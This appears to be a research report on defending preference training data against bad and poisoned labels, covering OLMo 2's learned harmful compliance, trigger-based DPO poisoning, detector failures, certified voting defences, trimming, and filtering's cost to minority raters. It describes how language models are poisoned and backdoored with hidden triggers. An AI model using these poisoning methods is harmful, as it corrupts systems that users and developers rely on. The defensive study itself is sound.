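Tagging adds the name of the source to each training example, so the reward model can learn that vendor X's raters like lists more than vendor Y's do. When the reward model scores answers, the developer supplies the tag of the source whose judgement should apply. Tagging preserves differences between sources that averaging would hide. But it doesn't isolate a source completely, because the model shares most of its parameters between tags. If only the distrusted source has labels on a topic, the model may apply what it learned from them under every tag.

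Excluding a source is the simplest treatment, but the hardest to undo if the developer hasn't kept a copy. It makes sense for bought accounts, since nothing they supply is reliable. Excluding a vendor with a different style of rating could do a lot of damage. In HelpSteer3, for instance, excluding Translated would remove the raters who handled the questions in languages other than English.

### Three treatments tried on OLMo 2

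*Probe-Based Data Attribution* has the fullest comparison on real training data. In it, Xiao and Aranguri tried removing labels, reversing them and excluding whole sources. They worked mostly with the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, which Ai2 trained with DPO on 378,341 preference pairs. Twenty language models wrote the answers and GPT-4o graded them. The highest-graded answer to each prompt became the chosen one, and another picked at random became the rejected one.

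The behaviour they found was a gap in the model's safety training. OLMo 2 nearly always refused a plain harmful request, but sometimes complied if the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 prompts of this kind, with 100 answers to each, it gave harmful answers 7.6% of the time. The version before DPO almost never did. A larger, 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model complied 25% of the time. Ordinary safety tests would miss the problem because they pose harmful requests without such additions.

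Xiao and Aranguri weren't looking for this behaviour in particular. They took real users' prompts and compared the answers from before and after DPO. For each prompt, they ran both answers through the earlier model, averaged its activations over each answer, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a list of numbers that represents how the behaviour changed. They did the same for the chosen and rejected answers in a sample of the training pairs, which gave the direction in which each label pushed the model. They then measured how closely each change in behaviour matched each label:

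similarity = (v · d) / (size of v × size of d)

Here v is the change in behaviour and d is the label's direction. Their similarity is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Clustering the results showed that the model had learned to use about six times as much bold type and to give longer replies to greetings. Another cluster matched prompts that the model had begun to answer harmfully with labels that marked compliance as better than refusal.

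To trace the behaviour more precisely, the researchers had another model, Grok 4.1, write 8,000 harmful prompts. They kept 150 that OLMo 2 answered harmfully only after DPO and only with a distracting instruction. They then averaged the changes across these prompts to get a single direction, called a probing vector. When they added it to the activations of the earlier model, that model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on prompts with distractions and hardly changed on prompts without them. This suggests that the vector represents the behaviour.

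They ranked all the training labels by similarity to the vector, changed the data and repeated the DPO training from the start:

| Change to the data | Harmful answers | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Refusal of safe requests (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 72.5% | 70.9% | 6.8% |
| Remove the top 30,000 | 2.9% | 72.9% | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Remove 30,000 at random | 6.7% | 72.0% | 70.6% | 8.8% |
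| Reverse the top 30,000 | 1.7% | 68.2% | 73.7% | 11.2% |
| Reverse 30,000 at random | 5.0% | 68.5% | 73.5% | 10.8% |
| Exclude four source models | 1.2% | 74.2% | not reported | not reported |

Removing the top 30,000 labels cut harmful answers by 63%, reversing those labels by 78%, and excluding four source models by 85%. Removal seems to have had only small side effects. The model's scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed within the margin of error, though it refused slightly more safe requests. Reversal lowered the mathematics score by about four points.

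The random rows make the reversal result less impressive. Reversing 30,000 labels at random also reduced harmful answers, by 35%, and lowered mathematics performance nearly as much as reversing the ranked labels did. Some of the 78% reduction may therefore come from disrupting the training in general. Xiao and Aranguri's confidence intervals cover differences between prompts but not between training runs. Removing 12,000 labels at random left the rate of harmful answers at 8.2%, so retraining can probably change the rate by half a point or more even without the ranking.

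The 85% figure isn't directly comparable either, because it comes from a different ranking, which compares each label with the 150 changes one at a time and keeps the best match. With the original probing vector, excluding four sources achieved 69%. The 85% version also removed far more data. The four models (two versions of InternLM, GPT-4o and Gemma-2-27B) wrote the chosen answer in 92,622 pairs, about a quarter of the dataset, and the researchers also removed the pairs in which these models wrote the rejected answer. They report no test that excluded four sources at random.

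Most of the discarded labels were probably harmless. InternLM-2.5-20B, the worst source in that ranking, had 1.4% of its chosen answers among the 3,000 most suspect labels, compared with the 0.8% expected if those labels were spread evenly over the dataset. GPT-4o graded every pair, so excluding the models that wrote the answers doesn't remove the judge that preferred them. Changing the grading instructions and judging the suspect pairs again might fix the cause more efficiently, but the researchers didn't try it.

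The labels are a mixture. In one that closely matched the harmful behaviour, a user asks for a medieval British insult for someone called Tobi. The preferred answer calls him dumber than a turnip, and the rejected answer declines to help. A reviewer who read only this pair could reasonably approve the label. But thousands of similar preferences apparently taught the model to treat a playful or precise instruction as a reason to comply.

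The best ranking also depended on how many labels the researchers changed. Gradients and toxicity ratings both beat the probing vector when the researchers removed the fewest labels. Gradients also beat it when the researchers reversed 12,000 labels, with 2.6% harmful answers against 6.3%. The probing vector worked best when they reversed 30,000, and it cost the least, at about $30 of computing time against $320 for gradients and $500 for toxicity ratings. But a developer can use it only after a trial round of DPO has produced the behaviour and somebody has noticed it.

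Xiao and Aranguri tested the treatments on one behaviour in one model. They also ran their search on OLMo 3, but didn't retrain that model on altered data. The search found a cluster of harmful role-play requests, on which the share of harmful answers rose from 39% before DPO to 70% after it.

### Official guidance and standards

The joint guidance of May 2025 is advice, mainly for organisations that use AI, such as US federal agencies and defence contractors. It sets no cutoff for when a developer should refuse a source. The agencies accept that they can't yet prescribe exact methods for filtering very large datasets, but they recommend cleaning the data before every round of training or fine-tuning, and checking any user feedback that enters the model as strictly as other training data. OpenAI's thumbs ratings would fall under that advice.

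Two of the agencies' recommendations could go wrong with preference labels. The agencies suggest using anomaly detection to remove data points that deviate statistically from the rest, but this could also remove sincere minority opinions. They also write that a gradual change in the data is more likely to be natural drift, while an abrupt change is more likely to be an attack. By that test, an attack that adds a few votes to each batch would look like drift.

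The guidance cites *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for its account of attacks. The taxonomy classifies attacks and mitigations and gives them common names, which helps developers describe a threat but doesn't tell them when to reject a batch. Banerjee and Aarne found no framework that defined security levels or gave concrete guidance for protecting AI systems against tampering. They recommend that NIST write voluntary frameworks of this kind.

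China does have a cutoff, set in a companion to the annotation standard. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets out safety requirements for generative AI services open to the public. Before collecting data from a source, which can be a website, a data supplier or a public dataset, a provider must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", the provider may not collect from that source. The provider must check again after collection, and may not train on the source's data if the share is above 5%. Both standards took effect on 1 November 2025.

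The 5% refers to the share of the data that is "illegal and unhealthy", not to the share of labels that are wrong. The term covers 29 kinds of content, including incitement to subvert state power, discrimination, infringement of intellectual property and invasion of privacy. A vendor whose raters always chose the longer answer could pass with a score of zero, and so could the app maker, because its recommendations of a loan app might break none of these rules.

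The clause doesn't fix the sample size, which matters near the cutoff. If 4% of a source's content is forbidden, a sample of 100 items will contain more than five forbidden ones about 21% of the time, causing the provider to refuse an acceptable source. If the true share is 7%, the sample will contain five or fewer about 29% of the time, and the provider will accept a source it should refuse. The suggested assessment for the filtered training data as a whole is stricter. Assessors check at least 4,000 items of each type by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

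The annotation standard requires the organisation to void a batch if more than 5% of its safety labels fail their check. Safety labels are meant to make the model's answers safer, and at least one reviewer must approve each of them. In a safety preference pair, the preferred answer must not contain any of the listed risks. For labels that teach ordinary skills, the organisation samples each batch by hand. It sends inaccurate labels back for relabelling, but voids the whole batch if it finds illegal content.

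Neither standard limits how much one source may contribute, though providers must use several sources for each language and type of data. They must also refuse commercial data if the seller can't vouch for its origin, quality and safety with supporting documents. Storing safety labels separately is only a recommendation, and it applies to all safety labels, not just suspect ones. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard for AI services, says it is unclear how far the stricter measures can be enforced, given competition between Chinese developers.

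### What developers disclose

The large developers disclose little about how they carry out these checks. OpenAI hasn't said how many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into the GPT-4o update, and most major developers no longer publish who their raters are.

The official texts would change this only slightly. Chinese providers must keep records that an assessor can inspect, and they must tell the public about the service's limits, its models and algorithms, and its use of personal data. They do not have to tell the public where the labels came from or how many they rejected. In the joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners say developers should ideally describe their filtering methods to customers and provide evidence, such as test results, that the methods work. Banerjee and Aarne consider data auditing, which includes filters and records of origin, "significantly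 underdeveloped" and doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary research funded.

Ai2 is the main exception. According to Xiao and Aranguri, its OLMo models are the only recent, competitive open models released with their post-training data, training code and intermediate versions. Access to these let two outside researchers find a safety problem, trace it to particular labels and retrain the model without them, which outsiders could not do for ChatGPT or Claude.

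## How much protection does this give against deliberate poisoning?

Quarantine works fairly well against an attacker who mislabels often and doesn't know how the developer checks labels, but much less well against one who does know. To estimate the protection more exactly, a developer needs a threat model, which states what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what the developer can still trust.

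### What the attacker controls and knows

A dishonest rater at a vendor can only choose between answers that someone else supplies, but a user of a public platform can also write the prompt. That user can therefore plant a hidden trigger, which is a word or phrase that makes the trained model misbehave only when a prompt contains it.

Influence scores can miss poisoned labels that rely on a hidden trigger. Suppose a reward model has one parameter for how much it rewards refusals in general, and another that adjusts this reward when the trigger is present. The validation set contains no trigger, so its loss depends only on the general parameter. The labels without the trigger completely determine that parameter, because the adjustment absorbs the effect of the triggered labels. Each poisoned label therefore has exactly zero influence on the validation loss. A real model wouldn't separate the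 two cases so neatly, but a validation set can't reliably reveal behaviour that none of its examples bring out.

Researchers who want a guarantee usually assume that the attacker knows everything about the model and its training. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) assumes the attacker knows the dataset, the model's design, the training order and all the training settings. This is pessimistic if the attacker is an ordinary rater, but reasonable if the attacker is an insider. Banerjee and Aarne also include nation-states, terrorist organisations and misaligned AI agents among the possible attackers.

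Assumptions about the developer vary more. Influence methods need a validation set that nobody has tampered with. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) assumes that the developer has no clean labels and knows only an upper limit on how many labels the attacker has reversed.

### How few labels can do harm

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measured how much poisoned data a defence has to cope with. They used DPO to train three models, Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B, on 42,537 comparisons from HH-RLHF. With a hidden trigger, poisoning 0.5% of the data, or about 212 comparisons, was enough to make a model give harmful answers. In earlier work, attacks on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm common in RLHF, had needed at least 4%. Pathmanathan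 and colleagues suspect that PPO is harder to poison because it learns in two stages, first a reward model and then the language model.

The 0.5% figure assumes an attacker who knows the model well enough to choose the comparisons with the most effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers on a scale of 1 to 5, and the average was 3.42 when the 0.5% was chosen this way and 2.26 when it was random. Random poisoning had to reach 4% of the data to get a similar score, 3.43. Llama 2 shared almost none of its most effective comparisons with Mistral or Gemma, so a developer can make the attack harder by keeping the choice of model private. This is only a partial defence, since Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top comparisons.

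Without a trigger, an attacker had to poison about 25% of the data even when the poisoned examples were well chosen, which Pathmanathan and colleagues consider impractical for a real attack. They conclude that developers should check prompts as well as labels for tampering. Training for fewer passes over the data, or holding the model closer to its starting point, also reduced the harm from triggers.

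An attacker with a narrow aim needs far fewer labels than the 25% figure, which describes an attempt to make a model harmful in general. In the earlier example, 200 votes for the loan app, about 0.2% of the dataset, were enough to outweigh the honest votes on borrowing money.

The number of poisoned labels may also matter more than their percentage. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a trigger in models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That research concerned pretraining text, not preference labels, but if the same holds for labels, collecting more honest ones won't weaken the attack.

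### How existing detectors fared

Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three detectors developed for image classifiers. One of them, spectral filtering, finds the direction in which the model's internal activations differ most across examples and removes the examples furthest along it. This direction often separates poisoned examples from clean ones in image classifiers, but it did not in the language models, even when 5% of the data was poisoned.

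Gradient clustering groups examples that pull the model in similar directions and discards small, isolated clusters. Most of the poisoned comparisons ended up in the same clusters as clean ones. The few clusters that were mainly poison contained only one to five comparisons each, so removing them would have made little difference.

The last detector removes the examples with the highest loss, because false labels should contradict what the model has learned. Removing the top 10% missed most of the poison. Removing low-loss examples instead caught about 60% of the poisoned comparisons the attacker had chosen for their effect, but missed most of those chosen in other ways. The model had probably already learned the trigger, which would give the poisoned examples low loss. A developer who doesn't know how the attacker chose the comparisons can't tell whether to remove high-loss or low-loss examples.

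### Letting separate models vote

Another approach limits the effect of each poisoned label instead of searching for them. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020), Levine and Feizi divide the training data into separate parts, train one model on each part, and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each label is used to train only one model, so changing it can change at most one vote.

Suppose 101 reward models compare an answer that recommends the loan app with one that doesn't, and they vote 70 to 31 against the app. An attacker who changes 19 labels can flip at most 19 votes, which leaves the result at 51 to 50 against the app. Reversing it would take at least 20 changes. In general, the vote withstands k changes if the gap is at least 2k + 1, which is 39 for k = 19, the gap in this example.

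The proof assumes the worst case, in which one changed label gives the attacker complete control of a model, so it doesn't matter how the attacker chooses the labels or what they know about the defence. The data also doesn't have to be clean to begin with, because if up to 19 of the labels are already false, correcting them wouldn't reverse the vote.

The guarantee depends on how the developer divides the labels among the models. A fixed rule should assign each comparison to a model according to its prompt and two answers, ignoring which answer won. If the rule used the winner, reversing a label could move the comparison from one model to another and change both models' votes. The 70 to 31 result would then be safe against only nine reversals. The guarantee also requires that training on the same labels always produces the same model.

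However, one person can supply many labels. If the app maker's employee gives 200, those labels could reach all 101 models. If the developer sent all of a rater's labels to the same model, the vote would withstand 19 dishonest raters, however many labels each gave. This works only if the developer knows which accounts belong to the same person. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) describes a variant that divides the data by date, which protects against attacks that start late enough or are short enough.

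A vote that is safe from poisoning can still be wrong, because 70 models can make the same mistake without being poisoned. The guarantee also covers only one comparison at a time. Reinforcement learning uses a very large number of reward scores, so the guarantee doesn't extend to the resulting language model. To get a guarantee for the language model, the developer has to have several language models vote.

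### Guarantees for language models

Ghitu and Wicker did this by dividing HH-RLHF into 20 parts, training a language model on each with DPO, and having the 20 models vote on every token of an answer. Each vote affects all the later ones, so the guarantee for a whole answer is no stronger than the weakest guarantee for any of its tokens.

With OLMo-1B, they could guarantee for 94.6% of test prompts that changing one training example would not alter the first token of the answer. For nine changed examples, the figure was 45.5%, which rose to 62.0% under a more elaborate voting rule with a run-off between the two leading tokens. On average, the guarantee covered the first six tokens of an answer against one change, but only half a token against nine.

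Ruling out a particular harmful answer is easier than ruling out any change to the answer, because the attacker has to gather votes for the same word. Five changes could alter the first token for up to 30% of prompts, but could force the first token of a specified harmful answer for only 0.9%.

Twenty models can withstand at most nine changes, far fewer than the roughly 212 comparisons used in the attack on DPO. A guarantee against 212 changes would need at least 425 models that all agreed, and each would have only about 100 of the 42,537 comparisons to learn from.

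In practice, the vote helped against far more poisoning than its guarantee covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, or thousands of comparisons, with an existing attack that targeted what models say about immigration, Donald Trump, Starbucks or Tesla. The vote lowered the attack's success rate in every test. The largest fall was for OLMo-1B and Trump, from 47.0% to 1.9%. But these results aren't guaranteed, and an attacker who knew about the vote and planned for it might do better.

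### What the vote costs

Each model sees only a fraction of the data, so it learns less. Levine and Feizi measured this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They also tried a version in which all the models share features learned from the unlabelled photographs, and only the labels are divided. The table shows the accuracy of the vote and the number of changes it could withstand for at least half of the test photographs:

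| Number of models | Accuracy, nothing shared | Added or removed photographs withstood | Accuracy, shared features | Reversed labels withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 70.2% | 9 | 90.9% | 25 |
| 250 | 55.7% | 5 | 90.3% | 124 |
| 1,000 | 44.5% | none | 89.0% | 392 |

When the models share nothing, adding more of them soon weakens the guarantee, because they become too inaccurate for their predictions to agree. With shared features, 1,000 models lose less than two percentage points compared with 50. Preference training is more like the shared version, since every model can start from the same pretrained language model. The guarantee then holds only if the attacker hasn't tampered with the pretraining.

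Training several classifiers doesn't have to take longer than training one. The computing a neural network needs grows roughly with the square of its width, so Wang and Feizi made each of 16 image classifiers a quarter as wide as the original. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 for the single large model. But classifying 50,000 images took 78 seconds instead of 14.

For language models, slow answers are the main obstacle. When Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 small models to choose software tools, a response took 150 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running the models in parallel removes the delay but takes far more hardware. Training only the last three layers made the vote about six times faster, because the models could share the rest of the calculation. It also lowered accuracy from 67% to 54% and the typical guarantee from 249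 changed examples to 163.

Better ways of dividing the data can help a little. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) describes a method that strengthens the guarantee by cutting the data into smaller pieces and giving each piece to several models. There may be little room for further improvement, though. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a task takes n clean examples to learn and the dataset has N, no defence can withstand many more than N/n poisoned ones. Voting already comes within a constant factor of that limit when it uses the most data-efficient models.

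If the conjecture is right, rare topics are very hard to protect. Suppose a model needs 50 labels to learn what raters prefer on borrowing money, and the dataset has 500 such labels. The developer can then train only ten models that learn these preferences, and five poisoned labels, far fewer than the 200 the app maker added, could be enough to tie or reverse even a unanimous vote.

### Removing the labels that could do the most harm

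Yang and colleagues keep a single model and remove the comparisons that would matter most if someone had reversed them. They study a simple form of DPO in which the model scores an answer by weighting a fixed list of features. Reversing a label then changes its gradient by the same amount at every point in training:

change in gradient = β × (features of chosen answer − features of rejected answer)

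β is the constant in DPO that controls how far the model may move from the reference model. The size of this change, s, is the same whichever answer won, so the developer can calculate it before training, and an attacker can't hide a comparison by reversing its label.

The developer sets K, the largest number of reversed labels to defend against, and removes the K comparisons with the highest s. If N is the number of comparisons and δ is the highest s among those that remain, the training gradient differs from the one that clean data would have given by at most:

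(Kδ + sum of the K highest s) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

The term divided by N accounts for the good labels lost, and the term divided by N − K accounts for reversed labels still in the data.

Suppose N is 10,000, K is 100, the 100 highest values of s average 1.5, and δ is 1. The bound is then 0.025 + 0.010 = 0.035. Without any defence, 100 reversed labels could change the gradient by at most 150/10,000, or 0.015. The bound therefore doesn't prove that trimming is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can't be used to rank defences. The actual error from trimming may be well below the bound if the removed labels resemble the rest, so an experiment is needed to find out whether trimming helps.

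One experiment used 160,000 comparisons from a public dataset, reversed 30% of the labels as a severe test, and measured each model's distance from one trained on clean labels. The results suggest that trimming is most useful when the attacker picks the comparisons that it removes anyway. When the attacker reversed exactly the comparisons with the highest s, trimming reduced the distance from 0.155 to 0.018. When the attacker aimed for a particular behaviour instead, the distance was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it (both models had a penalty that kept them near their starting point).

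A developer loses the guarantee if K is too low and throws away good data if it is too high. With smaller attacks, the defence sometimes did more harm than the attack. These results come from simple models built on fixed text features, with only preliminary tests on small neural networks.

### What a small trusted set can do

The defences above assume that most of the data is genuine. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what a developer can still learn when most of the data may be false. It assumes that an unknown share of the data, α, is genuine, and makes no assumptions about the rest.

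If α is one half or less, no method can always find the right answer, because the false data may look just like genuine data that supports a different conclusion. But an algorithm can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is roughly right. A few verified examples are then enough to choose from the list.

For instance, suppose a fifth of the raters are honest and the rest belong to four coordinated groups, each with its own consistent set of false answers. From the labels alone, the developer can see five patterns but can't tell which is honest. The developer then has ten randomly chosen labels carefully verified. If each false pattern disagrees with the honest one on half of all questions, the probability that a given false pattern matches all ten verified labels is 1 in 1,024. The probability that at least one of the four matches all ten is about 0.4%. With twice as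 many false patterns, the developer would need only one more verified label for the same confidence.

The method works because false data that resembles the genuine data can't change the result much, while false data that differs a lot forms a separate group that the algorithm can detect. This requires the genuine data to be fairly consistent. When the algorithm estimates an average, its error grows roughly in proportion to σ/√α, where σ measures the spread of the genuine data and α is the genuine share of all the data. Reducing that share from a quarter to a sixteenth roughly doubles the error. The verified examples must also come from the same population as the genuine data. The proofs cover problems with convex losses, such as logistic regression, but not the training of a whole neural network.

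*A Data Prism* (2017) applies the idea to crowdsourcing. Each worker answers a random selection of yes-or-no questions, and only a minority of workers are reliable. The number of verified answers the developer needs doesn't grow with the number of questions, but depends on the share of wrong answers the developer will accept.

An attacker could use that allowance to target a single topic. If the developer accepts errors on 1% of 100,000 questions, those 1,000 errors could include all 500 questions about borrowing money. Ten verified labels chosen at random would include a borrowing question only about 5% of the time. As with trial training, the developer has to check sensitive topics separately. Preference data may also break the method's assumptions, since users can pick their own questions and some questions have no single right answer.

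The theory is still incomplete. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out that earlier algorithms produced only inaccurate lists, so methods that used a trusted set to choose from them inherited large errors. Other researchers have posed as an open question how accurate a method with a trusted set can be.

### Checks beyond the data

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned training data could survive all 11 data-level defences they tested. They concluded that developers also need to check where data came from, audit whole datasets, and audit the model after training.

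Provenance records help because the developer can refuse a source it can't vouch for, even if nothing in the labels looks wrong. An auditor can also test the trained model directly for the harm, for example by asking it hundreds of questions about borrowing money and counting how often it recommends the same loan app. This would work even if every vote for the app had passed quarantine.

Draganov and colleagues found that audits detected poisoning only some of the time, and did worse when the behaviour depended on a hidden trigger. Banerjee and Aarne recommend examining the model's internal workings as well as its answers. They also recommend monitoring the model in use and blocking harmful actions as they happen, because a developer may never be certain that it is clean.

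## Which legitimate labels does filtering remove?

Every filter removes some good labels. When bad labels are rare, most of the labels it removes may be good, even if the detector is fairly accurate. The good labels it removes may also come mainly from raters whose opinions differ from the majority's.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose 200 of a dataset's 10,000 labels are bad, and a detector has an AUC of 0.80, the figure Min and colleagues reached for their planted length labels. Assume that the scores of good and bad labels each follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. An AUC of 0.80 then means that the average bad label scores 1.19 standard deviations higher than the average good one.

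To catch 80% of the bad labels, the developer has to set the cutoff 0.35 standard deviations above the average good label's score. About 36.4% of the good labels also score above that cutoff, so the detector flags about 3,560 good labels along with 160 bad ones. Roughly 4% of the flagged labels are bad.

The result depends heavily on how common bad labels are. In one of Min and colleagues' random samples, reviewers judged 13% of the labels wrong. At that rate, the same detector with the same cutoff would flag 1,040 bad labels and about 3,160 good ones, so about a quarter of the flagged labels would be bad.

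The developer can also raise the cutoff and look only at the most extreme scores. With 200 bad labels in 10,000, this gives:

| Labels flagged | Bad | Good | Share that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 13 | 35% |
| 100 | 22 | 78 | 22% |
| 500 | 61 | 439 | 12% |
| 3,724 | 160 | 3,564 | 4% |

At two minutes a label, reviewing the 500 most suspicious labels would take about 17 hours and find 61 bad ones. Reviewing all 3,724 would take 124 hours and find 160. Deleting even the top 20 without review would remove more good labels than bad ones.

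The top rows of the table are the least certain, because they depend on the shape of the distributions far from the average. Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the validation set pushes some labels with large gradients to the top of a ranking by chance. In real data, the most extreme scores may therefore be less reliable than the table suggests.

### Where to set the cutoff

The best cutoff depends on how much harm a bad label does if it stays and how much the developer loses by removing a good one. Call these H and L, and let p be the probability that a label with a given score is bad. Keeping the label has an expected cost of p × H, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × L. The developer should therefore remove it if

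p > L / (L + H)

To find p, the developer starts with the odds that any label is bad, here 200 to 9,800, and multiplies them by how much more common the score is among bad labels than among good ones. For the two normal distributions in the example, this gives

odds that the label is bad = (200 / 9,800) × e^(1.19x − 0.71)

where x is the label's score in standard deviations above the average good label.

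If losing a good label does as much harm as keeping a bad one, the rule removes a label only when p, the probability that it is bad, exceeds 50%, which removes only about one label in the whole dataset. If keeping a bad label does ten times as much harm, the threshold falls to 9%, and the rule removes about 46 bad labels and 263 good ones. Catching 160 bad labels makes sense only if keeping each one does about 66 times as much harm as losing a good one.

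The rule applies to each label's own probability of being bad, which can be much lower than the average for the flagged group. At the cutoff that catches 160 bad labels, the average flagged label has a 4% chance of being bad, but the least suspicious one has only a 1.5% chance. That is lower than the 2% chance for a label picked at random from the dataset, so the detector's score is evidence that this label is good.

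H and L also vary from label to label. One mistake or one lost label matters little on a topic with thousands of labels, but much more on a topic with 20. If the developer plans to review labels instead of deleting them, the value of the reviewer's time replaces L, and it is the same for good and bad labels. A label is then worth reviewing if p × H is greater than that value.

### A stricter cutoff can single out dissent

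The calculation so far treats all good labels alike, but an influence function gives more weight to labels that contradict the majority, whether they are slips or sincere opinions. Suppose 980 of the 9,800 good labels are minority-view labels, and their scores have the same distribution as those of the bad labels. The other 8,820 good labels score as before. The two cutoffs that caught 160 and 22 bad labels would then flag:

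| Cutoff | Bad labels | Minority-view labels | Other good labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 standard deviations | 160 | 784 | 3,208 |
| 2.41 standard deviations | 22 | 109 | 70 |

Raising the cutoff saves most of the good labels but makes the losses more uneven. A minority-view label is about twice as likely to be flagged as any other good label at the lower cutoff, and about 14 times as likely at the higher one, where more than half of the flagged labels are minority views. A developer who saw only the total number of false alarms would think the higher cutoff was much safer for everyone.

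### What spam filters did to genuine raters

In their study of spam filters, Fleisig and colleagues measured this problem with real raters. They considered 22 datasets, but most had no information about spammers or no longer included the spammers' answers, which left only DICES-350 and the Mechanical Turk survey.

In DICES-350, every rater labelled the same 350 conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. In the survey, every worker answered the same 16 questions about the work on a seven-point scale. Fleisig and colleagues ranked the raters by MACE, CrowdTruth and average kappa scores, and at random for comparison. They then removed more and more of the lowest-ranked raters and checked which raters remained.

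Filtering separated spammers from genuine raters most accurately when it removed only 2% to 4% of the raters, though in the survey even that was no more accurate than keeping everyone. In DICES-350, removing 2% to 4% means removing two to five of the 123 raters. Even if all five were spammers, 14 of the 19 would remain.

Removing more people also changed the opinions the data showed. For each question, Fleisig and colleagues compared the average answer of the remaining raters with that of all the genuine raters. In the survey, the two averages stayed close until the filters had removed about 5% of the raters, or ten people, and then diverged. In DICES-350, CrowdTruth increased the gap much faster than the other methods. Filtering by the three scores also generally reduced the variety of answers to each question, while random removal did not. CrowdTruth again had the largest effect.

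Fleisig and colleagues tested which spammers the scores can detect by replacing the real ones with two artificial kinds. All three scores were good at detecting spammers who clicked at random. In both datasets, CrowdTruth and kappa missed spammers who always gave the dataset's most common answer. MACE identified all of these in DICES-350 but failed in the survey, where most questions had the same most common answer, so a person who always gave it looked highly competent.

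The real spammers who stood out were more like the second kind. Figures from *DICES Dataset* (2023) show why giving a fixed answer can help a spammer avoid detection. Just over 60% of the ratings in DICES-350 are "safe", 33% are "unsafe" and 6% are "unsure". Someone who clicks "safe" every time without reading anything will therefore match about 60% of other people's ratings, while someone who clicks at random in the same proportions as everyone else will match only about 47%. A careful rater who finds many of the conversations unsafe may also match fewer ratings than someone who always clicks "safe".

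The way the spammers were identified is also a problem. Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed a larger collection that appears to include DICES-350, since it has 350 conversations rated by 104 people, the number left after removing 19 from 123. They flagged raters who disagreed with others unusually often, kept giving the same answer, or worked unusually fast or slowly, then inspected those raters' answers by hand and excluded 31 people from the whole collection.

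Some of the 19 "spammers" may therefore have been sincere raters who disagreed too often. If so, the benchmark counts removing them as a success, and the filters are even worse at protecting dissent than they appear. The manual inspection should have prevented some of these mistakes, but nobody can check how many. The 5% limit is based on only two datasets, so it is better treated as a warning than as a rule for other kinds of labels.

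### Who disagrees

Several studies have found that some groups of raters dissent more than others, at least when judging toxicity and safety. Filtering out dissent can therefore remove those groups' views disproportionately, as well as making opinion look more uniform.

In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 Americans to rate how offensive and how racist they found 15 social media posts. Five of the posts were racist towards Black people, five were in African American English and five contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard psychological scale of racist beliefs.

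For the racist posts, beliefs predicted ratings better than race did. Raters' scores on the racist-beliefs scale correlated at −0.51 with how offensive they found the posts, so the scale accounts for about a quarter of the variation between raters. Offensiveness ratings correlated at −0.37 with conservative politics and at +0.45 with the belief that hate speech causes harm. On average, Black raters rated the posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters rated them 3.59, a difference of about 0.3 standard deviations.

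The pattern was different for the other posts. Raters with more traditional values found swearing more offensive (a correlation of 0.25). The links were weak for posts in African American English. Raters who scored higher for racist beliefs were slightly more likely to call these posts racist (0.09), but Black and white raters didn't differ significantly in how offensive they found them.

Sap and colleagues then ran a study closer to ordinary data collection, in which 173 people rated 571 posts, with six raters per post. People with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, but ratings of those posts were no longer significantly linked to raters' politics, race or gender. Conservative raters now rated posts in African American English as both more offensive and more racist.

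An outlier filter would remove different raters depending on the posts and on who was hired. In the first study, 59% of the raters were liberal and 29% conservative, and the average rater found the anti-Black posts quite offensive. The filter would probably have removed more of the raters who saw nothing wrong with those posts. With a different group of raters, it could have removed those who found the posts most offensive.

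Homan and colleagues had 252 raters in the United States and India judge 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into giving unsafe answers. In one, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree" and the chatbot replied cheerfully that it would be there when the user returned. Of the 104 American raters who judged this conversation, 61 called it unsafe and 35 called it safe. Among the 23 Black raters, 70% called it unsafe, compared with 36% of the 25 white raters. Homan and colleagues suggest that the difference reflects the history of racial violence against Black Americans.

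A difference of that size can easily change the result of a vote. A majority of five raters would call the conversation unsafe about 25% of the time if each had a 36% chance of doing so, and 84% of the time if each had a 70% chance. However, Homan and colleagues chose this conversation as an illustration, and the groups are small. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points.

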